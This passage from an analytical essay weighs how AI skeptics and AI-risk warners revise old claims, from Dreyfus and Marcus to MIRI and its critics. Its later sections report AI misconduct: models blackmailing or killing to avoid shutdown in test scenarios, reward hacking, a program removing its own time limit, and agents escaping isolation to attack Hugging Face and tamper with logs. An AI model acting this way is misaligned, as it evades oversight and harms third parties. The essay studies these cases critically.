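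In Dreyfus's defense, he also quoted with approval Claude Shannon's idea of a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network. But neural networks run as programs on digital computers, which Dreyfus thought could not process information this way.

Later accounts have made Dreyfus's views more extreme. In 1966 The New Yorker summarized his 1965 report as saying that computers "can't, and won't" do what Simon predicted (reprinted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*). A post on the anthropology blog CASTAC says Dreyfus believed that a computer could not beat even a child. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he wrote in a 1992 book that formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. The 1965 report is less absolute. It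 mentions a child because one had beaten a particular program, and it predicts that computers will make a little progress at chess. Dreyfus's own summary is better evidence that he was wrong than these later accounts are.

### Marcus's lists

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. He called the results "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". GPT-3 could solve most of them, and Marcus then published 15 that it got wrong. He concluded that more data makes a model more fluent but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". GPT-4 could solve most of those 15.

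Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, set out this history in February 2025 and also argued that Marcus was now criticizing flaws that developers had already fixed. Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of American states with their populations, areas and incomes, and it left some states out. He had also asked it to count the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. He had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from the previous May. Todd put similar questions to o1, a paid model trained to reason before answering, and saw none of the same errors. He accepted that o1's tables probably still contained some mistakes, and he agreed with Marcus that AI agents did not yet work well.

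Using an old model as evidence is a mistake if the claim is about what AI can do, but not if it is about what most users get. Either way, it is not goalpost shifting. The more serious charge is that Marcus replaced each list after a model solved it and reached much the same conclusion every time.

Marcus had already answered that charge in 2022, when Scott Alexander made it. He agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but he saw the examples as only symptoms of a lack of "cognitive models of the world". He argued that more text would help a pattern matcher without giving it comprehension, so models would remain unreliable and he and Davis could keep finding failures. He offered to bet that they would find many in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he also expected them to.

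The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the lists on similar grounds. He saw them as tests of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, and argued that scientists should replace their tests as they learn more. He also pointed to a difference between GPT-3 and children that would remain even if a successor gave better answers. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, the equivalent of about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language after three years.

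Pinker's evidence concerns whether models learn as people do, not how much they can do. He admitted that networks like GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about their capabilities. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, which he attributed to its inability to represent intentions. People soon used its successors for all of these tasks. Either the successors had acquired something that functions like intentions, or the tasks did not require it.

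Alexander answered Marcus that a model's failures at one size are weak evidence about larger models. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He suggested 100 trillion for the human brain, while calling this figure "irresponsible". Each model had reasoned better than the one before, and Marcus could not name a kind of problem that no successor would ever solve.

Alexander also doubted that silly mistakes reveal a missing faculty. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but one example is enough to show that a mind can make such mistakes and still grow up to reason well. Alexander suggested that people's models of the world may also be built from pattern matching, which gets deeper with more brainpower. He put the chance of this at close to 50%.

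### What would have refuted Marcus

Predicting that critics will find mistakes in a system doesn't test whether it has understanding, because people make mistakes too. Marcus's position included at least three claims that needed different tests.

The claim about reliability is the easiest to test. Before a model comes out, someone could commit to a procedure for writing new questions, then give the questions to both the model and ordinary people and compare their error rates. Marcus could write the questions himself and make them as tricky as he liked. He would be right if each new model made as many errors as the last, and wrong if the models' error rate fell to the human level and stayed there. His lists could not settle this because he chose questions that the current model failed. Any later model was likely to do better on those questions, and any new list would again show failures.

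The claim that AI systems lack a model of the world is harder to test. Researchers could look inside a network for something that tracks the state of a situation, or change the situation in an unfamiliar way and check whether the network can predict what happens. Correct answers to an old list of questions would be weaker evidence, especially once the list and its answers had been published and could have entered the training data.

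Marcus's claim that more data would not be enough has never had a clear test. His proposed bet was about a GPT-4 with "basically the same architecture but with more data". Models like o1 still rest on a language model, as Todd says, but they are also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. A supporter of Marcus can say that developers did invest in a different approach, though a critic can reply that he wanted systems with explicit models of the world and that o1 is not one. To settle this, Marcus would have had to say in 2020 which changes would count as a different approach.

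On the five checks, Marcus can point to a standard he has held consistently, since he was already asking for trustworthiness when he wrote about GPT-3. Unreliability also remained a problem in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra presented a mistake in its own experiment as a finding. But if failing the GPT-2 list was "a clear sign" that the approach was wrong, solving most of it was at least some sign that the approach was better than he had thought. In 2022 he conceded the point about individual examples but did not change his view of the approach.

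### Promoters and the AGI bar

Marcus has also made the reverse accusation. In 2023 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that AGI was "not too far off", defining it as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus replied that this "dramatically moves the goal posts". He wrote that lowering the standard to an ordinary person's was like lowering a basketball rim from 10 feet to 7. Eighteen months earlier, Marcus had defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond a human's. He recalled no controversy about that definition at the time.

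Legg thought the skeptics were the ones moving the bar. He wrote that some people now wanted to set it so high that most humans would not pass, and that this "just shows how much progress has been made".

The two definitions are closer than the basketball comparison suggests, since intelligence "comparable to" a human's is not obviously a higher bar than doing better than a typical person on virtually everything. Marcus also restated Legg's "virtually all" tasks as "many" tasks, which made the new bar look lower than it was. His objection makes most sense as one about reliability. He pointed out that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person. That level of reliability is a good standard for a tool, but as a standard for general intelligence it would exclude nearly everybody, which was Legg's complaint.

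Marcus had a reply to Legg that did not depend on the accusation. He listed things typical people could do that he thought machines could not, such as coping with strange situations on the road, answering questions about a new film or summarizing a text without making things up. He had proposed the film test in 2014, so he did not devise it in response to Legg. If he was right about these tasks, AGI had not arrived by Legg's definition either, and they disagreed only about how soon it would.

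Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, had some rights that depended on OpenAI not having reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the announcement. We therefore cannot assume that everyone with money in AI wants a low bar for AGI.

The agreement of October 28, 2025 reduced both incentives. It introduced the expert panel and, Scientific American reports, gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, even those that come after AGI. But how strict the panel can be depends on its criteria, and OpenAI's charter does not say how to measure whether AI outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work. Claude Fable 5's results on the Remote Labor Index would clearly fall short of that standard if the index's freelance projects represented the whole economy, but they do not. OpenAI might prefer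 to count separate tasks, on which models do much better than on complete jobs. If the panel published its method before OpenAI announced AGI, outsiders could tell whether anyone had changed the standard to fit the result.

### Motives and famous cases

Dated statements can prove that someone changed a standard, but they rarely show why. Hofstadter is unusual because he talked openly about what he stood to lose. In 2014 he said that if a small chip could trivialize minds like Chopin's or Bach's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. He therefore had a strong motive to belittle machines, but we can't tell from that motive which of his revisions were sound. There was good evidence that a narrow program could play chess well, and in 2023 he conceded a great deal about language models even though he hated the conclusion.

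The dates of published statements can also mislead readers about when someone changed their mind. Hofstadter told the Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified" by AI's progress, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the meeting in a 2019 book. Someone who read only his 2022 essay and the 2023 interview would think he had changed his mind within a year.

Even people who have dealt with Marcus disagree about him. In the discussion under Todd's article, one reader said Marcus had repeatedly responded to him in bad faith. Another said Marcus was willing to admit mistakes when people pointed them out without attacking him.

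The choice of cases is also a problem. Hofstadter, Dreyfus and Marcus are famous examples partly because each made a specific claim that a machine's performance later contradicted. Critics have much less reason to look for skeptics who turned out to be right, and they cannot show that a skeptic who was always vague was wrong. It would be just as easy to collect failed predictions by AI optimists. Dreyfus found that Herbert Gelernter, who built an early program for proving geometry theorems, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, which did not happen. Simon's chess prediction came true 30 years later than he had said it would.

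A fairer method is to choose the people before looking at how they reacted. The February 1996 New York Times article, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, comes a little closer to this because the reporter asked several people about the same event within days. Only Hofstadter clearly lowered his opinion of a test he had once believed in. Searle and Simon kept their existing standards. Kasparov and his computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, reacted in the opposite way to the AI effect. Both said they had begun to sense artificial intelligence in a machine for the first time, and Friedel called it "a weird form of intelligence". Reporters look for people who disagree, so these proportions mean little, but even this small group reacted to the machine's success in different ways.

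## What was said about danger, and how it was reread

People who warned about AI also have to account for their old statements. For two decades Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued that advanced AI would be extremely hard to make safe. They developed most of their arguments before modern language models existed. When GPT-4 came out in 2023 and turned out to be sensible, obedient and fairly good at ethics, critics asked why MIRI wasn't less worried. MIRI replied that the critics had misunderstood its concerns.

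### Specifying human values

Matthew Barnett made a careful version of this criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI, had described *value specification* as a hard problem, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving it. He defined value specification as producing an explicit function that rates any outcome about as reliably as an ordinary person would. GPT-4 works much like such a function, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and read its rating.

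Barnett concluded only that one of two hard problems looked easier than MIRI had said, so its staff should be more hopeful. He began with a disclaimer, which some readers still missed, that he was not saying MIRI expected AI to fail to understand human values. A system could understand them perfectly and still be useless as a function, because it might lie or stay silent. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone knew how to make an AI care.

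His evidence came from MIRI's own essays and talks. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother to be far from the center of a burning building, and a device granting the wish by throwing her out. The wisher hadn't specified that she should survive unhurt, or countless other things that people never think to mention. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. A year earlier, he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". GPT-4, by contrast, usually does what people mean.

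Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He said the hard part was getting those judgments into its *preferences*, meaning what it acts to bring about. He compared good predictions to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful parts if anyone could build the machine. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because a complicated target is harder to instill in an AI than a simple one.

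Bensinger explained why an AI might learn the facts about human values without adopting the values. False beliefs lead to mistakes that training can correct, but an AI can have the wrong goals and make no mistakes. One commenter objected that developers can penalize bad choices in training just as they penalize false predictions. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that pleasing its trainers will help it do so, it will behave exactly as they want, and there will be nothing for training to correct.

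Soares added that MIRI had never been aiming for an ordinary person's moral judgment, because a superintelligence would pursue its goals so forcefully that developers would need to find goals that stay good when taken to extremes. Yudkowsky's best-known proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares did not expect the next generation of models, if their training data stopped at 1990, to invent an idea like this when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He called this only a tangential test, and it takes some effort to run because ordinary models' training data already includes the idea.

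### What the older texts support

MIRI's emphasis on caring predates 2023. In the abstract of his paper on value learning, Soares warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI's 2017 research agenda used contraception to illustrate the same point. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

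But the same agenda calls writing out an operator's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". In his 2017 talk, Soares divided the critical work into designing a good process for learning values and making sure the AI pursues what the process learns. A reader at the time would have concluded that MIRI thought both parts were hard. These texts are hard to reconcile with Bensinger's later statement that MIRI never considered a function like Barnett's an important part of the problem.

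Bensinger's own essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) shows how MIRI connected the two problems. According to the essay, an AI would understand people but ignore them because programmers have to write its goals at the start, before they fully understand human values themselves. They can't simply tell the AI to adopt better goals once it is smart enough, because they would have to code that instruction for a machine that doesn't yet know what the words mean. GPT-4 did know what such words mean, at least as well as most people, while it was still weak enough for its developers to retrain. That removes one step of the argument, although developers must still get the AI to adopt the goals.

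The older texts also give mixed support to the claim about idealized values. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that people would need "full-fledged moral arguments" to settle the borderline cases of words like "good", which supports Soares's reading. But in the same passage he described the real problem as "one of communication", which supports Barnett's. Anybody could say what was wrong with the rescue of the mother in the burning building, so hers is not a borderline case. Yudkowsky had also recommended building an AI for one limited task before anything more ambitious, but he still thought it would be difficult to convey even a task like curing cancer without killing the patients. Understanding such a task takes ordinary judgment, which GPT-4 has a good deal of.

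Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares many of MIRI's worries, thought Barnett had misunderstood the problem but that GPT-4 still had to be some good news. A GPT-4 without moral common sense would have been bad news, so this follows from conservation of expected evidence. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language skills so early, and called this an update to some of their models. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI built around a language model was a small reason for hope, but thought the success of deep learning in general was a much bigger reason for pessimism, because its systems are so opaque.

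Bensinger also asked what anyone could do with GPT-4's moral answers. He wrote that a program could just as well phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. The comparison understates GPT-4's usefulness, because a developer can consult a model millions of times while training another one, and developers already use models as graders in this way. But Bensinger was right that the value of a model's moral answers depends on whether anyone can make an AI pursue what they recommend.

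In 2023 Soares estimated that choosing something worth pursuing was less than 20% of the whole problem. If so, MIRI could concede Barnett's point and remain very worried, because most of the problem would still be unsolved. But Soares gave that figure after GPT-4 came out, and specification does not seem like such a small part of the problem in the older texts. MIRI's staff had good reasons not to become optimists, but given their earlier writing, they should have conceded more about specification.

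### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Two years later Barnett made a much broader accusation. By then he had co-founded Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, with the long-term aim of automating all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the three attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that AI trained by anything like current methods will develop alien preferences and, once it is powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

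Barnett and his co-founders wanted predictions about the weaker systems that already exist and did not demand to see a hostile superintelligence. They called a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated neither language models nor how easy it would be to make models this capable behave in a friendly way. Yet whenever new evidence appeared, the two said that their theory had always been compatible with it. Barnett and his co-founders left open whether Yudkowsky and Soares were reinterpreting their old claims or had always been too vague to be wrong.

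Reinterpreting a prediction is a different fault from making a vague one. Critics can hold people to a prediction they later reinterpret, as Barnett tried to do in 2023. People who were vague have nothing to retract, but they also deserve no credit when events seem to bear them out. The dispute over values involved some of each. MIRI plainly wrote that specification was hard, but it never said what a machine would have to do to show that it was easier than MIRI thought.

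The essay also compares suspicion of friendly chatbots to suspicion of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everybody, but that is implausible without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out how chatbots become friendly. Developers correct a model repeatedly until it sounds helpful, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, so it would probably sound helpful whatever its goals were. Its friendliness is therefore only weak evidence about its goals, and gives no reason to think they are bad.

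When a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, several commenters objected to its demand for empirical evidence. One argued that some dangerous behavior will appear only in very capable systems, so if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry about future models even if no current model could do it. This is a fair defense of reasoning ahead of the evidence, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty in the book's title, which would need strong support for every step of the argument.

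In a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. disputed what the theory predicts. Barnett and his co-founders thought it most naturally predicts that people would catch today's AI systems plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answered that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, the lack of such plots is hardly evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, but they also have less evidence in their favor, at least until systems are more capable.

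One part of the dispute, whether developers get what they train for, is easier to test now. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only adjust genes, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like raising a child than like evolution, so developers mostly get what they train for. A commenter objected that developers have much less control than this implies, because they adjust the connections through a crude score and "see what works".

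OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows how both sides can be right. S.K. points out that its training rewarded flattery, which OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid. The model therefore behaved as it was trained to, but not as OpenAI wanted. To distinguish between the two views, researchers would have to test whether models also develop goals that their training didn't reward.

### Were the six behaviors predicted?

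In the online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behavior that they think support their theory:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
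- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Language models drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They wrote that the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and his co-founders answered that all six behaviors are rare and distinctly human, and noted that Hitler was a real person. S.K. replied with odder examples, such as a GPT-4o persona obsessed with spirals. S.K. also denied that Grok's outburst came from users trying to break it. The outburst followed an instruction from xAI not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which few people would take as a request to imitate Hitler.

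The grounds for predicting that AI systems would cheat are older than MIRI's work on AI safety. A commenter on the repost of Barnett and colleagues described a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle toward a target. They rewarded it for riding toward the target but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point. In 2004 a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight section. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

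Yudkowsky says he realized in 2001 that AI safety might need work, so the bicycle example came before his warnings, though the Lego robot example did not. Claude's cheating therefore supports a warning that he shared with much of the field. It counts against the expectation that reward hacking would disappear as models got smarter. It does little to favor alien drives over the ordinary view that developers often reward the wrong thing, because both views led people to expect cheating. The same is true of sycophancy, since people tend to give high ratings to answers that flatter them.

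Nobody in the exchange produced an earlier text that predicted anything like MechaHitler or chatbots that feed users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares could hardly have written one, because they hold that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict". They can claim to have expected some strange behavior, but that was a fairly safe prediction. It would have been riskier to predict how often models would misbehave and whether the rate would fall as developers worked on it.

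The theory of "human drives" has the same problem. Barnett and his co-founders proposed it after seeing the list, and human behavior is so varied that almost any misconduct would fit. They also did not say how often they expected misconduct. Each side is more skeptical of the evidence it dislikes. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behavior because training produced it, but models also learn from stories about blackmail and murder. They can reply that bad behavior is more informative because it appeared despite the training. This is a good reply for blackmail but not for flattery, which the training rewarded. Barnett and his co-founders treat everyday friendliness as direct evidence of what models are like and set harmful behavior aside as rare. Rarity is a good reason to expect little harm from an ordinary conversation, but it is less reassuring when a system acts millions of times a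 day.

Several commenters thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals might be just as dangerous. S.K. observed that making AI safe might then be no easier than keeping 1930s Germans from becoming Nazis. Another commenter replied that this argument differs from the book's and needs its own evaluation, which seems right. Someone warning about AI may switch from arguing about alien drives to arguing about human ones, but should then say that the six behaviors no longer support the original theory.

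Commenters also argued about financial motives. One distrusted Barnett and his co-founders because their company profits from faster AI progress, and another answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year. Barnett pointed out that he had been expressing doubts about AI risk since at least 2023, before he thought of starting the company. Yudkowsky said that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he turned from building AI as fast as possible to making it safe, and in the early 2020s he gave up on finishing the technical work in time and began warning the public. These were real and difficult changes of mind, but both were toward greater alarm, so they are little evidence of how he would respond to good news.

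### Danger signs that looked dull

Alexander made the opposite complaint in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, that people stop finding warning signs alarming once they appear. In 2010, he recalled, it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals and do things that its creators neither programmed nor wanted. It would edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI had done all of these things, and he found every case boring. (His list is a memory from 14 years later, so it is weaker evidence of what people once said than MIRI's dated essays are.)

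In Alexander's view, language models lied whenever they made up claims that they had the information to recognize as false. But this looked like a side effect of training them to please human raters. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to break up his marriage. Nobody at Microsoft had intended this, and it looked like the result of buggy code.

The cases of AI escaping its limits were just as disappointing. The Japanese startup Sakana built an "AI scientist" that wrote computer science papers, and it removed a time limit its developers had set. Jimmy Koppel examined the case and found that the program simply showed a language model an error and asked for a fix. When the error was that time had run out, the model removed the time limit.

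OpenAI asked its o1 model, also known as "Strawberry", to hack into a protected file, but set up the test badly, which left the file out of reach. The model exploited a mistake in the setup and got the file anyway. OpenAI called this benign but noted that it had elements of "power seeking", because the model had acquired extra resources when it could not otherwise reach its goal.

Alexander concluded that nothing will ever seem scary "after a real AI does it". He imagined a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape and copy themselves across the internet, and people leave the problem to cybersecurity staff. He could not say this attitude was wrong, since GPT-4's habit of inventing journal references is no reason to live in fear of it. But he thought the attitude made it very hard to draw a red line.

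Koppel's explanation is a better reason than boredom to discount a danger sign, because it concerns how the program worked. Someone could also test it, for instance by enforcing the time limit without showing the model an error. If the program still tried to get around the limit, the explanation would be incomplete.

Even a correct explanation of this kind may not show that the behavior is harmless. People dismissed Sakana's program partly because it had no malice, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not think an AI needs malice to kill people. They fear a system that removes whatever stands between it and its goal, as Sakana's program did on a tiny scale. Anyone who dismissed the program because it was not malicious therefore needs to explain why malice matters. The program was safe mainly because it was weak and the obstacle was trivial, so people who dismissed it on those grounds should worry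 more about the same behavior in stronger systems.

### The comparison with ape language

A more scientific objection is that researchers have been seeing scheming where there is none. In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace trained a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky to sign and at first believed Nim was making sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was often copying signs the teachers had just made.

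In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compare research on AI *scheming* with earlier research on ape language. They define scheming as the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They argue that ape-language researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They see similar mistakes in scheming research and urge AI researchers to avoid them, but they do not argue that AI systems cannot scheme.

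Their criticism applies well to parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's list. When a model in an invented scenario kills someone to avoid being shut down, it may be preserving itself, or it may be continuing a story that seems to call for a murder. Researchers can't tell which from a single transcript, but they can run the same scenario without the threat of a shutdown. If the model kills as often as before, self-preservation is not the reason.

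Defenders of such experiments reply that critics miss the point when they call the scenarios artificial. One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues wrote that the experiments were meant only to show that a behavior was plausible. One clear case is enough for that, just as one ape that made sentences would have proved that an ape can. Nim's case, however, was not clear. Proof that a behavior is possible is also weak evidence of how often it happens outside the laboratory.

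The objection that a scenario is artificial should carry less weight once similar behavior has occurred in a real setting. Skeptics of AI danger who raised this objection in 2025 implied that real incidents would be better evidence, and a year later they had one to consider.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran as *agents*, which can take many actions on their own, and OpenAI had tried to isolate their environment from the internet. They got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. On July 21 OpenAI said that the models were its own.

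METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account of the agents' behavior. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary for the safety group Redwood Research that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

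The investigators had limited access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions. A reader of the report on LessWrong still criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. This is a good reason for some caution, though OpenAI had little to gain from findings this embarrassing.

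Much of the strongest evidence against an alarming reading of the attack comes from OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI describes the attack there as an unintended byproduct of models trying to solve a test, and treats reward hacking as a common problem in training. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But Muncaster (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine that OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot".

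The software developer Simon Willison also combined a dull explanation with a dramatic description. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) summarized the incident as a model with its guardrails off attacking another company to steal the answers to a test. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. One of his lessons was that unequal access to the best models makes it harder for people to secure their software. Alexander had imagined a similar future, in which an AI breaks out and people discuss cybersecurity, but Willison did not find the incident boring.

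People who had warned about AI danger saw more significance in the incident. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz called it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. He wrote that people would have dismissed it as too on the nose if it had been fiction. One of the investigators reacted differently in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

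One warner found the attack predictable and another found it surprising. These reactions are compatible, because a person can expect AI systems to break out of tests eventually and still be surprised that hundreds of agents did it together in 2026. As Carlsmith argued about GPT-4, only the surprising part should make them more worried. Mowshowitz was partly surprised too, because the attack matched the predictions more closely than he had expected. He is right that others had predicted this general kind of event, since hacking out of a test was on Alexander's list two years earlier. To show that warners had also predicted the coordination between agents, he would need to cite dated texts that describe it.

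The excuses from 2024 apply less well to this case. Sakana's developers had not tried to stop their program from editing its code, whereas OpenAI had built controls to isolate its agents, and the agents got around them. In 2024, o1 exploited a mistake in OpenAI's own test, but the victim in 2026 was another company, which had not agreed to take part. Some of the old excuses still apply, because OpenAI had again given the models hacking tasks and had turned off some of the protections that customers' models have.

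The incident also partly rebuts the complaint that danger signs come from invented scenarios, since nobody wrote a story in which the agents were supposed to attack Hugging Face, and the damage was real. The warning about attributing human traits still applies to claims about what the agents "wanted", because investigators have to infer this from what the agents wrote and did. According to a passage that readers discussed under LessWrong's copy of the report, one agent described another agent's activity as malicious and declined to take part. This makes it harder to say that the agents simply could not recognize an attack, and it is evidence against the idea that all copies of a model will automatically join together against people.

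Barnett and colleagues, three danger skeptics, had set out their position in an essay eight months earlier, before the attack. They wrote that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, and named reward hacking as one. They can therefore accept the whole incident without changing their main conclusion. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and nothing in METR's findings suggests a plan to kill anyone.

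Danger skeptics had also argued that developers can make AI safe as they made cars and planes safe, by noticing problems and fixing them. The break-in is a harder case for that claim. According to OpenAI, agents had already communicated in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Either OpenAI understood these events at the time and did not fix the problem quickly enough, or it missed the kind of warning the method depends on. Skeptics can reply that the company eventually found the cause and that nobody died, but they should still be less confident that developers will always catch a problem while it is small.

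Those who warned of danger also have something to concede. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted alien goals, but the agents' apparent goal was a good score, much like the rewards that led the simulated bicycle to ride in circles in 1998. The attack is strong evidence that reward hacking can become dangerous in capable systems. It is much weaker evidence that a future AI will have goals that its training never rewarded, or that it will kill everyone. Both sides can check OpenAI's claim about its usual safeguards. If similar agents attack outside systems with those safeguards switched on, the most reassuring explanation of the July break-in will no longer hold.

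## The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

People had predicted break-ins like the one at Hugging Face only in general terms. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis specifically years earlier, and at least one had said what it would mean if an AI solved it.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple formula. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day.

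### What people had said beforehand

Most of the statements in the table come from mathematician Olle Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). In a later post, *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), he recalled his own forecast from a seminar in Sweden. The August statement is from Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

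| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT | An AI that could prove it "is not one I'd want to meet" |
| September 2024 | Gary Marcus | An OpenAI employee was "misleading" the public by suggesting the ambition to have AI solve it |
| September 2025 | Häggström | If anything happened in the near term, AI would be involved |
| August 2026 | Scientific American | The problem was "no closer to being solved" than a week before |
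| October 2026 | Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, as reported | A proof might come in 2050 |
| November 2026, days before the proof | Metaculus, a forecasting site | The central estimate was 2035 |

Only Sutherland said what such a proof would mean, and he added that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". The others predicted who would find a proof or how far off it was, so those who were wrong only made a bad forecast, as McDermott did about chess. Marcus can still argue that nobody had good grounds for the ambition in 2024, but he should concede that it was realistic, because an AI helped to achieve it about two years later.

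The forecasts were badly off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July. He thinks the 2035 figure slightly overstates how wrong people were, because many Metaculus forecasters rarely update their numbers, but he doubts they expected anything like 2026. Claude did no better when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

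Scientific American's statement may well have been true when it appeared, but it was a poor guide to the future because progress came in a few large jumps. The first came on October 6, when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems, including a weaker version of the hypothesis called quasi-Riemann. After that, a few people stopped trusting long forecasts. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement suggested a proof was still several years away. Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

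Forecasters who were wrong about Riemann should also expect other hard problems to be solved sooner. Bettors on prediction markets revised their estimates this way within days. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the market odds of the most famous open problem in computer science, P versus NP, being settled before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50%. He thought 5% had been too low but considered the jump an overreaction.

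### Was it the most often named warning sign?

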